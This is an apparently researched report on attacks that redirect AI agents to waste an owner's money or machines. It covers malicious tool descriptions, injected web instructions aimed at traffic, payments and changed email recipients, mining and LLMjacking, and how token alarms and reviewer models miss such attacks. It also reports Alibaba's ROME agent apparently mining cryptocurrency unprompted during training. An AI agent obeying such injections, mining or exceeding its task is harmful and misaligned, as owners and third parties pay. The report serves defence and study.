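### Checking the tool and checking the record

Zhang and colleagues first tried two programs that scan MCP tools for security problems. MCP-watch reported the same 13 problems in the normal tools and the malicious ones. MCP-scan gave a single warning, about the harmless description of a calculator.

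Token counts did not reveal the attack either. The researchers ran each user task five times without the attack and measured how much its token use varied. The tokens added by one hidden question fell within the normal range for every type of tool. With browser tools, where normal use varies most, an attacker could add up to eight hidden questions before the total stood out. Five runs give only a rough idea of the normal range, but an alarm triggered only by unusually high token use in a session would evidently miss many of these attacks.

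Reading the full record worked better. When a task was over, another model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, read everything the agent had received and done. In one version, the researchers asked the model whether the record contained a hidden attack through a tool, and in the other, whether the agent had strayed from the user's task and wasted resources.

| Question to the reviewing model | Attacks flagged | Harmless sessions passed |
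|---|---|---|
| Is there a hidden attack? OpenManus with Qwen | 96% | 95% |
| Is there a hidden attack? OpenManus with Gemini | 69% | 100% |
| Is there a hidden attack? OWL with Qwen | 39% | 91% |
| Is there a hidden attack? OWL with Gemini | 40% | 94% |
| Did the agent stray? Average of all four | 99.8% | 19% |

OWL divides work among several agents and leaves a longer, more tangled record, in which the reviewer missed about three in five attacks. When asked the broader question, the reviewer caught nearly every attack but also flagged four in five harmless sessions.

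Suppose a company runs 1,000 sessions and an outsider has used 10 of them. At the study's average rates, a reviewing model asked the narrow question would find 6 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 49 other sessions. If asked the broad question, it would find all 10 but wrongly flag about 800 others. A person could look through 55 sessions, but checking 810 is hardly better than checking all of them. Either way, the review comes after the owner has paid for the hidden work, and the owner must also pay for the model to read the record.

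### What mining needs and what it leaves behind

A mining program runs number after number through a fixed calculation, looking for one that gives a low enough result. The cryptocurrency's network rewards whoever finds such a number. Most miners join a pool, a service that hands out work, collects results and shares the reward. Monero, the currency in the case below, uses a calculation designed for ordinary processors, so an attacker can mine it on a rented server with no special hardware.

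To mine cryptocurrency on someone else's server, an attacker first has to run a program there. A redirected agent can do this for him if its host lets it execute code, as the hosts in Triedman and colleagues' tests did. The program also has to keep running, which it can't do if the host runs code in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) and deletes the sandbox after each task. Finally, the server has to reach the mining pool, directly or through another computer, to receive work and return results.

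The need for time follows from how little one machine earns. If it makes h guesses per second, the whole network makes H, and the network pays out R coins per day, the expected daily income is

(h / H) · R

Monero's network creates 0.6 coins about every two minutes, so R is about 432. Suppose a server contributes two millionths of the network's guesses and a coin is worth $300. The attacker earns about 26 cents a day, before the pool's fee. If the server's owner rents it for 20 cents an hour, the owner pays $4.80 a day for a machine that may be doing little besides mining. At these rates, mining is profitable only for someone who does not pay for the machine, and earning much takes many machines or a long time.

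An owner who suspects a problem would look for mining in different places from wasted tokens:

| | Outsider uses the model's reasoning | Outsider mines on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the owner | Tokens on the model provider's bill | Machine time, electricity and slower work |
| Where to look | The agent's messages and tool calls | Running programs, processor load and outbound connections |
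| Effect of cancelling the model key | Stops the use of that key | None on a miner that is already running |
| Effect of disconnecting the tool | Stops further questions from it | None on a miner that is already running |

The miner does not use the language model. Installing it may take an agent one or two tool calls, after which the token count can look normal for weeks. Stolen reasoning is harder to distinguish from mining when the owner runs the model on their own hardware, because both then appear as processor load and mining on the same machine slows the model down.

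According to MITRE ATT&CK, this kind of theft can use so much of a machine's capacity that the machine stops responding. Attackers often target servers and cloud systems because these have the most spare capacity. They also target containers, the packaged environments in which many companies run software, because an exposed control interface makes it easy to start new ones.

Careful attackers avoid slowing the machine that much. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, analysed a program that attackers had aimed at its honeypot, a decoy server that imitated an unprotected language model. The program let them control the machine remotely, install a miner and run commands with the permissions of Ollama, a widely used program for serving open models. It also disguised the miner as a normal system process, limited its processor use, set it up to survive removal attempts and passed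 its traffic through other machines. An alarm for high processor load or a list of known mining pools might miss such a miner.

These attackers targeted the model server directly and did not need to mislead an agent. Akamai's evidence can help owners recognise a miner, but it does not show how likely a redirected agent is to install one.

### Symantec's captured attack agent

In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an attack agent whose instructions cover both kinds of theft. The agent uses one victim's AI model to reason and is meant to mine cryptocurrency on other victims' machines. Symantec had set up a honeypot that looked like an unprotected AI service, and during the summer the agent's operators mistook it for a real model and sent it their entire working prompt. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026)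 gives the fullest press account.

The prompt instructed the model to look for new targets, break in through common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install miners. It allowed up to 100,000 steps without a person's approval. About 74 tool definitions came with the prompt, many more than were listed in its summary. They included tools for scanning the internet, attacking web frameworks such as Django and Laravel, copying exposed databases, and controlling a botnet (a group of captured computers). The prompt also included text meant to stop commercial models from refusing.

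In this design the exposed model only plans. The operators' own software carries out the scans and break-ins against separate victims, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026). The planning uses the model owner's tokens or machine time, and the operators stay anonymous and don't risk a ban from a model provider. Symantec classes this as LLMjacking. It is not redirection in the sense used here, because the operators bring their own agent and write its whole task. Their search for models does, however, include MCP servers, along with self-hosted models, test systems that companies have put online in a hurry, and gateways that pass requests on to a company's paid accounts.

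A full run could be expensive for the model's owner. If each of the 74 tool definitions took 150 tokens, the definitions alone would add 11,100 tokens to every model call. Over 100,000 calls they would come to

11,100 × 100,000 = 1.11 billion tokens

which cost $2,220 at $2 per million without caching. But 100,000 is only the limit the operators wrote into the prompt, and Symantec did not observe a run of that length. The honeypot recorded the prompt and did not execute any of the agent's tools.

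A day later, the honeypot received a second request, from a different address, for the model to decode a string. The string contained a script for installing XMRig, a common Monero miner. The script appeared to be meant for servers that handle video from smart cameras, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have hidden the miner and erased logs. The honeypot did not run this either. The script is good evidence that somebody planned to mine on other people's machines, but not that anyone succeeded.

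The honeypot also received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for model services, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for exposed configuration files, and the total is not a count of attacks by the captured agent. One attacker can use many addresses, so the number of addresses does not show how many attackers there were.

Some press coverage reported the operators' instructions to the agent as things it had already done. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that the agent deployed miners, stole credentials and recruited other AI systems. The article acknowledges that Symantec did not say how many victims the agent had compromised, if any. It also opens with a user whose job-hunting agent secretly installs a miner, a different attack from the one Symantec captured. iXBT Live's *Вредоносный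 ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, a short Russian summary of coverage in The Register, is more careful. It reports that the researchers had no evidence that the tool had been used in real large-scale attacks, though they considered it ready for use.

Symantec's reading of the design is still plausible. The tools include ways to find more leaked keys and open models, and the company describes each compromise as "capable of funding the next". If the owner of one exposed model shut it off, the operators could move to another.

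Other companies have caught outsiders using exposed models to run attack tools. Zenity Labs, in *Bring Your Own Agent*, reports three operators who did this on its decoy servers between March and May 2026. Two ran automated programs that test whether systems can be broken into, and the third used OpenAI's Codex agent to help reverse-engineer websites. On 12 June, the cloud security company Sysdig (2026) observed an automated hacking tool using an exposed model as its planner. Sysdig also cites a count of roughly 175,000 publicly reachable Ollama installations in more than 130 countries, but nobody knows how many of these installations outsiders have used in this way.

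Several independent observers have found evidence that exposed models are used as planners, while the evidence for mining in Symantec's case consists of a prompt and a script. Owners can prevent outsiders from using their models as planners by requiring a login on any model server reachable from the internet. Thieves also trade access to such models, as a later section describes.

### Signs of mining that nobody had requested

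Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba found signs of crypto-mining by an agent that no outsider had redirected. Wang and colleagues describe the case in *Let It Flow* (2025), their paper on the ROME model and the software they built to train it.

ROME's developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely. The program ROLL managed the training, ROCK ran each attempt in a sandbox, and iFlow CLI maintained the agent's context. During these attempts the agent could call tools and run code, which is the first requirement for mining.

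The first warning came when a firewall in Alibaba's cloud flagged traffic from the training servers, including some that resembled mining. The team initially suspected an intruder or a badly configured network, but the alerts kept returning. They compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with attempts in which the agent was calling tools and running code. None of the tasks included instructions to mine. Wang and colleagues regard the behavior as a side effect of the training, which rewarded the agent for results and left it free to try many actions.

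The match between alerts and records is good evidence that the agent's own actions produced the traffic. The paper gives much less detail about the mining itself. It describes traffic consistent with mining and states that the agent diverted processors to it, but does not report a wallet, an amount earned or the hours of machine time lost. The paper also does not establish that ROME aimed to make money or had any use for it, though some news coverage described an agent that broke free and set out to make money.

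It is also hard to rule out that something the agent read suggested mining. An agent's context includes more than its task instructions, and a downloaded software package or a web page might have contained mining code. Applying the first section's test, which is to search the context for such a prompt, would require the full records of the attempts.

The most useful precaution is to let the training servers contact only approved addresses, and it depends little on knowing why the agent acted as it did. Such a rule could have stopped a miner from reaching its pool. The firewall also detected the traffic without information about the agent's reasons.

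## Sending an agent's traffic to outside addresses

Alibaba's firewall detected ROME's apparent mining because a miner must communicate with other computers. In other cases, an outsider wants the traffic itself. A visit to a web page can earn advertising money, a request can carry a payment, and a message may contain useful information. There is less evidence for these uses than for wasted tokens. It comes mainly from four surveys of live web pages, one laboratory benchmark and one software flaw that has since been fixed.

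### Three ways to change the destination

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare the prices of two printers and email the result to a colleague. A shop's page might contain a link or a hidden instruction that sends the agent to another site. A price-checking tool might return half the answer and refer the agent to another service for the rest. A malicious tool description might cause the agent to send the email to a stranger instead of the colleague. The changed recipient is the hardest of these to spot in a log, because the agent makes the expected number of calls to the expected tools and only one value is wrong.

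The traffic appears to come from whichever computer opens the connection. If the agent controls a browser on the user's laptop, the visit comes from the user's internet address, and the user may be logged in to the site. If a search company fetches pages for the agent, the visit comes from that company. The attacker's address need not appear in either case.

| Purpose | Who receives the traffic | Who appears to have sent it | Who pays | Evidence |
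|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits that earn advertising or referral money | A site the attacker owns or promotes | The user, or the company that fetches the page | The advertiser or shop, plus the agent's owner for tokens | Observed attempts, no confirmed earnings |
| Calls to a paid service | A seller or payee the attacker chose | The user, through their account or wallet | The user | Observed attempts, no confirmed payment |
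| Request floods | A third party's website | Whoever runs the machines that send the requests | The target, and whoever runs those machines | Demonstrated with a web crawler, only proposed for redirected agents |
| Messages routed through an outsider | The attacker, who may forward them | The user | The user, mainly in lost privacy | Demonstrated in a laboratory |

### Visits and payments on live web pages

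A visit can be worth more to an attacker than it costs the agent's owner. If the agent reads a page of 5,000 tokens once, at $2 per million, the owner pays 1 cent. An advertiser might pay 50 cents for a click on that page, if the advertising network does not discard the click as automated. If a shop pays 5 per cent commission, whoever's link brought the buyer would earn $4 on an $80 printer. The user would pay the normal price and receive the right printer, so would have little reason to investigate.

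Some website owners already publish instructions meant to bring in visitors through AI systems. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed counts in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for known phrases, added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, and checked the matches. They confirmed 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages. In the archive alone, about one site in 87,000 contained any. These figures are minimums because the search could not find unfamiliar wording, most other languages or text inside images.

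Of these instructions, 1,262 (8.2 per cent) were meant to make the AI send its user to a different site, but all of them were on a single site out of the 2,042 affected. Another 346, on ten sites, were meant to plant links in the AI's output. A further 598 were traps for automated visitors, some of which were meant to make the agent reveal itself by contacting an outside address. Site owners set these traps to detect agents, not to earn money from their visits.

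In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, describes hidden text that directs users to a particular site and calls it one of the most widely deployed patterns. But his example ends with the same phrase as the 1,262 instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on a single site, so both accounts may describe the same site.

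Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported attempts to trigger payments in March 2026. One page pressed agents to subscribe the user to a paid plan for an AI service, and another asked for a donation. Others tried to make an agent buy running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal. The four surveys counted such attempts in different ways:

| Survey | What it counted | Aimed at traffic | Aimed at payments |
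|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 15,387 instructions | 8.2% sent users to another site; 2.2% planted links | No separate category |
| Unit 42 | Its own detections, with no total given | 8.1% promoted a site in rankings or recommendations | 6.2% |
| Sewani | Ten selected examples | One | Two |
| Google | Suspicious pages in a web archive | Described, but no share given | No separate category |

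The shares cannot be added together or averaged, partly because the same case can appear in more than one source. Both Unit 42 and Sewani include the $5,000 instruction. Sewani also chose his ten cases to illustrate different techniques, so his two payment cases do not show that a fifth of all such instructions are meant to obtain money.

Neither Unit 42 nor Sewani reports that an agent made a payment. Sewani considers the $5,000 instruction ready for use in an attack because it gives an exact amount and exact steps, but a prank could contain the same details. Google examined instructions to delete a visitor's files and concluded that most came from individuals who seemed to be experimenting or joking. It also found a 32 per cent rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026, but it counted only data theft and destruction as malicious, so the rise is not evidence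 of more attempts to divert traffic or money.

Google also found a page that tried to lure AI readers to a second page, where the text never finishes loading. The agent's owner pays for any of that text that reaches the model and for the time the agent spends waiting. The site's author has to send the text and earns nothing from the visit, so this looks like a way to deter agents.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow the instructions. They took 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The rate was 3.9 per cent when the models received plain text and reached 8 per cent for small models. Some of the lower rates are misleading because about a quarter of the runs with the full server response failed, mostly when the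 page was too long for the model.

Asking a model to write a summary is a reasonable way to test an injected instruction to recommend a site, since the model only has to change its answer. It is a poor way to test an instruction to make a payment, which requires an agent to open another page, fill in a form and use a stored card. Even a low success rate could be worthwhile for someone who wants visits, because publishing the text costs almost nothing and it can stay online for a long time. About two-thirds of the affected pages already contained an injected instruction in archived copies from a year earlier.

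### What a spending permission adds

Most of these payment attempts require an agent to navigate a checkout page designed for people. Machine-payable services remove that obstacle. The best-known standard is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025. It is named after 402, a long-reserved web status code for "payment required".

An agent requests some data. The server replies with code 402, a price and the details of the account to pay. The agent's host, or wallet software connected to it, signs a payment, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar. The agent then repeats the request with the payment attached, and the server checks the payment and returns the data. No one has to open an account or type a card number, so a program can buy a single answer for a fraction of a cent.

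The user grants a spending permission so that the software can pay without asking each time. If the user has to approve every payment, a redirected agent can waste tokens but cannot spend money unnoticed. With a broad permission, an instruction in a tool return can lead the agent to pay a recipient chosen by the attacker before anyone sees the payment. Payments in digital currency are also usually harder to reverse than card payments.

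A limit on each payment would stop the $5,000 transfer, but not a series of small ones. Suppose the permission allows 10 cents per call, with no limit on the total, and a malicious server draws the agent into 30 paid calls:

30 × $0.10 = $3.00

That is about four times the 76 cents that 30 calls cost in input tokens in the earlier example, and caching does not reduce it. Charging for each call also gives the attacker a financial motive, because he earns money from every extra call. The looping tools in earlier sections cost the owner money but earned the attacker nothing. This attack is hypothetical. It follows from how such services work, but the web surveys do not record it.

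### One request that became thousands

An attacker who wants to flood a website with requests would rather send them from someone else's machines, to save his own capacity and hide the source of the attack. In January 2025, the German security researcher Benjamin Flesch showed how OpenAI's web crawler, which fetches pages for ChatGPT, could be used this way.

AI Incident Database's *Report 4541* (2025) reproduces an advisory about an OpenAI service that accepted a list of links and opened every one. The service did not limit the length of the list or check whether many of the links led to the same site. An attacker could send one request containing thousands of links to a victim's website, and OpenAI's crawler would contact the site thousands of times from servers in Microsoft's cloud. The traffic would appear to the victim to come from OpenAI.

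Flesch's published test code started only 50 requests. Dataconomy's *Can ChatGPT be used for DDoS attacks* (2025), which relies on a report in The Register, gives a possible rate of 5,000 per second. In invented numbers, suppose an attacker sends 5,000 links each second and each link is 40 bytes long, so he sends 200 kilobytes per second. If the website answers every request with a page of 100 kilobytes, it has to send

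5,000 × 100 kB = 500 MB per second

or about 43 terabytes a day. At 9 cents per gigabyte, the website's owner would owe nearly $3,900 a day, although many sites would stop responding long before that.

The flaw can no longer be exploited. Flesch got no useful response when he first tried to reach OpenAI and Microsoft. CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites* reports that he later updated his advisory to say OpenAI had disabled the vulnerable service. The evidence is a researcher's demonstration, not a recorded attack.

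Flesch describes an ordinary programming error. It is also not redirection as defined here, because no one had to get a language model to open the links. An agent that calls its model before every request would produce much less traffic. If each model call took five seconds, an attacker would need 25,000 agents to produce 5,000 requests per second.

An agent that can write and run code has no such limit. In the OverServe tests, Claude Sonnet 5 probably wrote a program to repeat its thousands of status checks. An attacker might try to aim a program like that at someone else's website. Triedman and colleagues suggest a similar use for hijacked machines, but neither study tested it.

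### A changed recipient

The main evidence for changed parameters comes from *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which tested malicious tool descriptions on agents with access to 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. As in MCP-ITP, a description could change how the agent used legitimate tools even if the agent never called the malicious one.

Each test combined an ordinary request with a malicious description. In one example, the user asks the agent to email a colleague, and the description includes a claim that all email must go to a different address for secure routing. Wang and colleagues used language models to help generate the cases and checked them by hand. They ran each case on 20 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and recorded which tool the agent called and with what values. They report 1,348 cases, but their counts for the three attack types add up to 1,497.

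| What the malicious description does | Average success |
|---|---|
| Changes a value in the call the user asked for | 46.7% |
| Imitates a common tool and makes the agent call a different one | 36.7% |
| Adds a harmful call before or during an ordinary task | 26.7% |

Changing a value worked best, perhaps because the agent still appears to be doing what the user asked. The average covers all kinds of changed values, not just recipients' addresses. With the plainest wording, success ranged from 8.2 per cent on Qwen3-14b with reasoning off to 90.2 per cent on o1-mini. As in MCP-ITP, reasoning made the Qwen models more vulnerable. On Qwen3-32b, it raised the rate from 37.1 to 65 per cent.

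Small changes in wording could greatly affect an attack's success rate. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the plain version succeeded in 47.7 per cent of cases, but a version marked as important succeeded in only 6.4 per cent. Agents rarely refused outright, and the highest refusal rate, that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was below 3 per cent. Most attacks that failed did so because the agent ignored the malicious text.

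These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The test also ended once the agent chose a tool call, so Wang and colleagues did not measure whether a real mail service would have delivered the messages or whether a user would have noticed the wrong address before sending.

If an agent did send a message to an attacker's address, the message would come from the user's own account and pass the usual checks on the sender. The wrong address would probably appear in the user's sent folder, but many people would look there only after the intended recipient asked where the message was. An attacker could keep the recipient from asking by forwarding the message after reading it.

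## Who gains, who pays and when service fails

When an attacker redirects an agent, the charge goes to whoever has the account with the model provider or owns the machine. The user whose task was disrupted may lose nothing, and some of the harm can reach people who have never used the agent. The attacker usually gains far less than the victims lose.

### Where the loss lands

| Arrangement | Who bears the loss | What they lose |
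|---|---|---|
| A customer pays a model provider by the token | The customer | Money, up to any spending limit |
| A software company sells an agent for a flat fee | The software company | Profit on the subscription |
| An operator runs a model on its own processors | The operator | Electricity and capacity |
| Several users share those processors | The other users | Speed, and sometimes access |
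| The agent sends a flood of traffic to a website | The website's owner | Bandwidth charges or availability |

A customer who pays by the token at least gets a bill that rises with the waste. The model provider earns its usual margin on the wasted tokens, so it has less reason than the customer to look for waste, unless it fears losing customers over surprise bills.

An operator with its own processors gets no such invoice, and electricity is usually the smaller part of its loss. Zhou and colleagues measured 3,159 watt-hours of use under attack, which would cost about 47 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Lost capacity can cost much more. In the same study, harmless work on the attacked machine slowed by about half. An operator that rents eight graphics processors at $2 an hour each and loses half their capacity for ten hours wastes $80.

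Other users of the machine wait longer, and they usually cannot see the records that would explain the delay. This is less of a danger with large commercial providers. Luo, Dai and colleagues argue in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, without testing it, that these providers isolate customers well enough that one agent's heavy use of a model is unlikely to make it unavailable to others.

The owner of a flooded website is least able to find out what happened, because the traffic comes from the agent's machine or a cloud company's servers. The best evidence for this kind of loss is still the flaw in OpenAI's crawler, although it did not require redirecting an agent.

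### When a flat fee no longer covers the cost

Suppose a software company charges $20 a month for an agent and pays a model provider by the token. If a customer runs n sessions a month and an attacker redirects k of them, the company has

20 − (n − k) · c − k · a

dollars left, where c is the cost of a normal session and a is the cost of a redirected one. The fee is invented, but Zhang and colleagues provide realistic session costs from their tests of malicious tool servers. Their most expensive normal session cost 2.5 cents and their most expensive attacked session cost $3.40.

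With 100 normal sessions, the company spends $2.50 and has $17.50 left for its other costs and profit. With six redirected sessions among the 100, it has

20 − 94 × 0.025 − 6 × 3.40 = −$2.75

At the study's median costs of 1.4 cents for a normal session and 71.5 cents for a redirected one, the company would start losing money at the 27th redirected session. The customer pays $20 either way and may not notice anything.

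A malicious customer can do this on purpose, as in the OverServe attack. If he runs 200 sessions a day at $3.40 each, he costs the company $20,400 in a 30-day month, more than it collects from 1,000 subscribers.

Many companies would cut him off long before that, because their plans include a usage allowance. An allowance limits the company's loss but passes part of it to honest customers. If a malicious tool server redirects a customer's agent, the agent may use up the month's allowance in a few days, leaving the customer to buy more or wait.

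### From waste to lost service

A spending limit has the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose a company gives its agents a budget of $500 a month. At the highest costs Zhang and colleagues report, that pays for 20,000 normal sessions but only 147 attacked ones. When the money runs out, the agents stop answering customers and checking code, although every machine still works. Zhang and colleagues say that the attack can interrupt the work if there is a budget, and that the cost keeps growing if there isn't.

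Providers also limit how many tokens an account may use per minute. Three agents that each run the earlier example's 30-call session in the same minute process a total of 1,134,000 input tokens, which would exceed a limit of 1 million. The provider then refuses or delays further requests from the account, including those from agents that have not been redirected. The company can therefore lose service while its monthly bill is still small.

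An agent can also exhaust the machine it runs on. A background program, like the two that Ash started in the live test, takes up memory until someone stops it. If each forgotten program takes up 50 megabytes, 80 of them fill the memory of a 4-gigabyte server. Downloaded files and stored conversations can also fill a machine.

### Thirty-six flaws in 16 agents

In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, Luo and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents with a program called AgentDoS and found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them. Each flaw let a user make the agent unresponsive by filling its memory or disk.

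The attacker in these tests is a malicious customer who types requests into an agent's public web page and does not redirect anyone else's agent. The researchers ran all the agents on their own machines, so the results come from live tests of real software, not from recorded attacks.

The attacker's method depends on when the agent frees memory. If it does so at the end of each request, he has to exhaust the memory with one request, for example by asking the agent to load the same huge file a thousand times. If the agent keeps the conversation in memory until the session ends, he can fill the memory over many messages. One agent kept this history without sending it to the model, so the model's limit on input length never stopped the history from growing.

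Some agents never delete the files they download. One of them stopped each download after 30 seconds, or about 300 megabytes, and limited the number of turns in a session. The attacker could simply start new sessions. On a disk of 10 gigabytes, 34 downloads would be enough:

34 × 300 MB = 10,200 MB

He would need fewer in practice, because the agent's own software takes up space. Both limits worked as intended, but neither covered the files left by earlier sessions.

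AgentDoS looks for such flaws in two stages. In the first, it searches an agent's source code for instructions that store data in memory or on disk, and works out when the agent frees that space. It discards instructions that a user cannot influence or that have a clear size limit. This left 2,025 candidates across the 20 agents.

In the second stage, a language model writes ordinary requests that might make the agent run one of these instructions. AgentDoS sends each request and gives it a score

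S = 0.5F + 0.5R − N

F measures how close the request came to the chosen instruction, R is the percentage of the machine's memory or disk that it used, and N is how many times AgentDoS has already selected it. Subtracting N keeps the search from returning to the same request forever. The model then rewrites the request with the highest score. AgentDoS repeats this until the agent stops responding or 20 minutes have passed.

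The researchers confirmed all 36 flaws by hand. AutoGPT had seven and AgentScope had six, together more than a third of the total. Fifteen flaws now have numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The model charges came to about $44 per agent, or roughly $25 per flaw, which an attacker could easily afford.

Luo and colleagues tested the agents on small machines. Each agent had only the memory and disk space its developers required, or 4 gigabytes of memory and 10 gigabytes of disk space where the developers had set no minimum. A larger server would take longer to fill, but files an agent never deletes will eventually fill any disk.

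AgentDoS may also have missed many flaws. Luo and colleagues report a detection rate of 94.7 per cent, based on finding 36 of only 38 known flaws. They found the other two by examining 103 of the candidates that AgentDoS had not flagged. If the remaining unflagged candidates contained flaws at the same rate, AgentDoS would have missed about 39 in all, more than it found. The true detection rate could therefore be nearer to half, though two cases are too few for a firm estimate.

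Deleting all stored data promptly would be a poor remedy because developers often cannot predict which files an agent will need later. A strict limit on downloads could stop an agent from finishing a review of many research papers. Developers also use some of the stored data. In the five best-known agents, about 62 per cent of the instructions whose data was never freed had operational uses such as logging, and the rest belonged to tools such as downloaders.

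Hidden text on a web page might lead an innocent user's agent to the same download tool. Luo and colleagues did not test this, but they describe another way to involve an innocent person. The attacker fills the disk almost to its limit and leaves. When the next user downloads an ordinary file, the agent fails, and the maintainer's records link the failure to that user.

### Large bills without an attacker

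An agent can also run up a large bill because of an ordinary software fault. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed reports of agents that had overspent, dated 2023 to 2026, from the public issue trackers of 21 projects. Khan also found 47 supporting entries, such as requests for a missing spending limit. The causes Khan identifies are faults and missing controls, not attacks.

The most common cause was an agent that kept retrying, which accounted for 27 of the 110 entries. Another 22 involved costs that the owner could not see properly, 13 involved a growing context, and 12 involved the lack of an overall budget. In 11, an agent passed work to several others and their combined spending got out of control. These counts are approximate, because a second person who assigned the causes independently agreed only moderately with the first. Their agreement score was 0.44, where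 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A single user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days. In another project, a component that observed an agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens to its model in one call, which would cost $4 at $2 per million tokens.

Khan does not claim to know how often agents overspend. He chose projects partly because they had a budget setting or a complaint about cost, and he could not search companies' private records. As a check, he took 20 popular projects without filtering for cost problems and found likely cases in 12 of them, though only one person classified these. He found no overrun that was caught before at least one user paid for it, but people seldom report charges they avoided, so he may have missed such cases.

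The catalogue shows that an owner could explain an unexpected bill in many innocent ways. An agent that retries a broken tool produces much the same record as one that checks an attacker's status tool, and a badly designed tool can fill the context just as a malicious one does. A user whose agent had been led into a loop might well report it as a bug.

Investigating may also cost more than the attack did. If an engineer's time costs $60 an hour, one hour costs as much as 18 of Zhang's most expensive sessions. A single owner therefore has little reason to examine one odd session. But a company that can compare many customers' records may find that unusually long sessions all involve the same tool.

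### What the attacker earns

An attacker who only runs up someone else's bill earns nothing from it, so he needs another motive, such as a grudge or a competing business. He doesn't need much money. Li and colleagues spent about $3 to tune a malicious tool for one task, and after that the victims pay for every call.

Crypto-mining brings in money for attackers. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* describes an intruder who used compromised credentials to mine Monero in a US technology company's cloud account in January 2026. The intruder started machines in several regions, gave an outside account access, and changed settings so that the company could not easily shut the machines down. The intruder's wallet had received a total of 88.89 coins, worth about $41,000, though some of that may have come from other victims.

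CrowdStrike says such hijackings usually cost between $10,000 and more than $100,000, but does not give the affected company's loss. At CrowdStrike's price of about $461 per coin, the hypothetical server in the earlier mining example would earn the miner 40 cents a day and cost its owner $4.80, so the owner would lose $12 for every dollar the miner gains.

Reselling access to language models can be more profitable because other people already pay for that access. In autumn 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described a growing trade in LLMjacking. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, some groups break into accounts, while others, called "LLM Mixers", combine the stolen access and sell it to subscribers. The sellers measure each subscriber's use and hide where the requests come from.

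In one case, a group that Google calls UNC6993 obtained keys to a victim's models, tried to create more keys and switched on further services. The charges quickly passed $100,000. The passages TechRadar quotes from Google give no number of minutes, although TechRadar claims that costs can reach six figures in six minutes. Another attacker kept creating and deleting accounts to get around usage limits, and watched the victim's billing page to track the charges.

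This account doesn't include the resale price or the sellers' income. If the sellers charged a fifth of the normal price, $100,000 of stolen use would bring in $20,000, and the victim would lose $5 for every dollar the sellers earned.

CrowdStrike describes a similar case from May 2026. An intruder had a long-term access key to a company's cloud account, but the cloud service would not let him use its models until someone completed a form. He gave himself administrator rights and probably completed the form himself. He then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, about 1,650 per second, before the service slowed his requests.

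The requests varied widely in length, model and region, so CrowdStrike concludes that most probably came from the intruder's own customers. The intruder also sent tiny test messages, apparently to check that the service was still available. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) says such attacks can use up a victim's quota and disrupt its operations as well as add charges.

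CrowdStrike does not report the final bill, as Shivam notes in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*. It may have been much smaller than the number of requests suggests. If each request had 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, at $2 and $10 per million, then all of them would cost

200,000 × ($0.002 + $0.002) = $800

The average request would have to cost 50 cents for the total to reach $100,000. Some requests returned errors, and the provider may not have charged for those.

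CrowdStrike also discusses "cost harvesting", in which an attacker drives up a victim's AI costs to cause financial harm. The category comes from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Cost harvesting was the most common technique in the ATLAS group called "Impact", which made up 8 per cent of the ATLAS techniques CrowdStrike observed between July 2025 and June 2026. That figure is not a share of incidents or money lost.

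The May case fits the definition of cost harvesting poorly, because an intruder with paying customers wants the account to keep working and the victim's bill is a side effect of the intruder's business. CrowdStrike still discusses LLMjacking under cost harvesting, so a count of such attacks may include attackers who weren't trying to cause financial harm.

All of these cases began with unauthorised access, and none is evidence that anyone redirected an agent. Google and CrowdStrike use their findings to recommend closer monitoring, which they also sell, so they have a reason to emphasise the threat. However, they have access to incidents that few outsiders can examine.

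The cases suggest that someone who wants free use of a model would probably prefer a stolen key to redirecting other people's agents. With a key, he can send any question and get the answer directly. With LeechHijack, which took answers through other people's agents, he would have to wait for a victim to call his tool, and the answers were often wrong. Redirection makes more sense for an attacker who wants to cause damage or who is paid each time the agent calls his service.

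### Refunds and liability

The provider normally charges the account holder first, even if someone else caused the usage. Mint reports that hackers ran up $449 overnight in charges for Anthropic's and OpenAI's services to a startup founder, Colin Parsons, who woke to about 50 emails about charges of a few dollars each. If the provider refunds such charges, it bears the loss, because it has already used the computing power.

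The contract and the provider's goodwill determine whether the account holder gets the money back. Someone whose key was stolen can argue that a stranger used it, and may be able to point to an unfamiliar address or a sudden change of model. The owner of a redirected agent has a weaker argument because they chose to connect the tool, their own software sent every request, and the session began with a task they wanted done.

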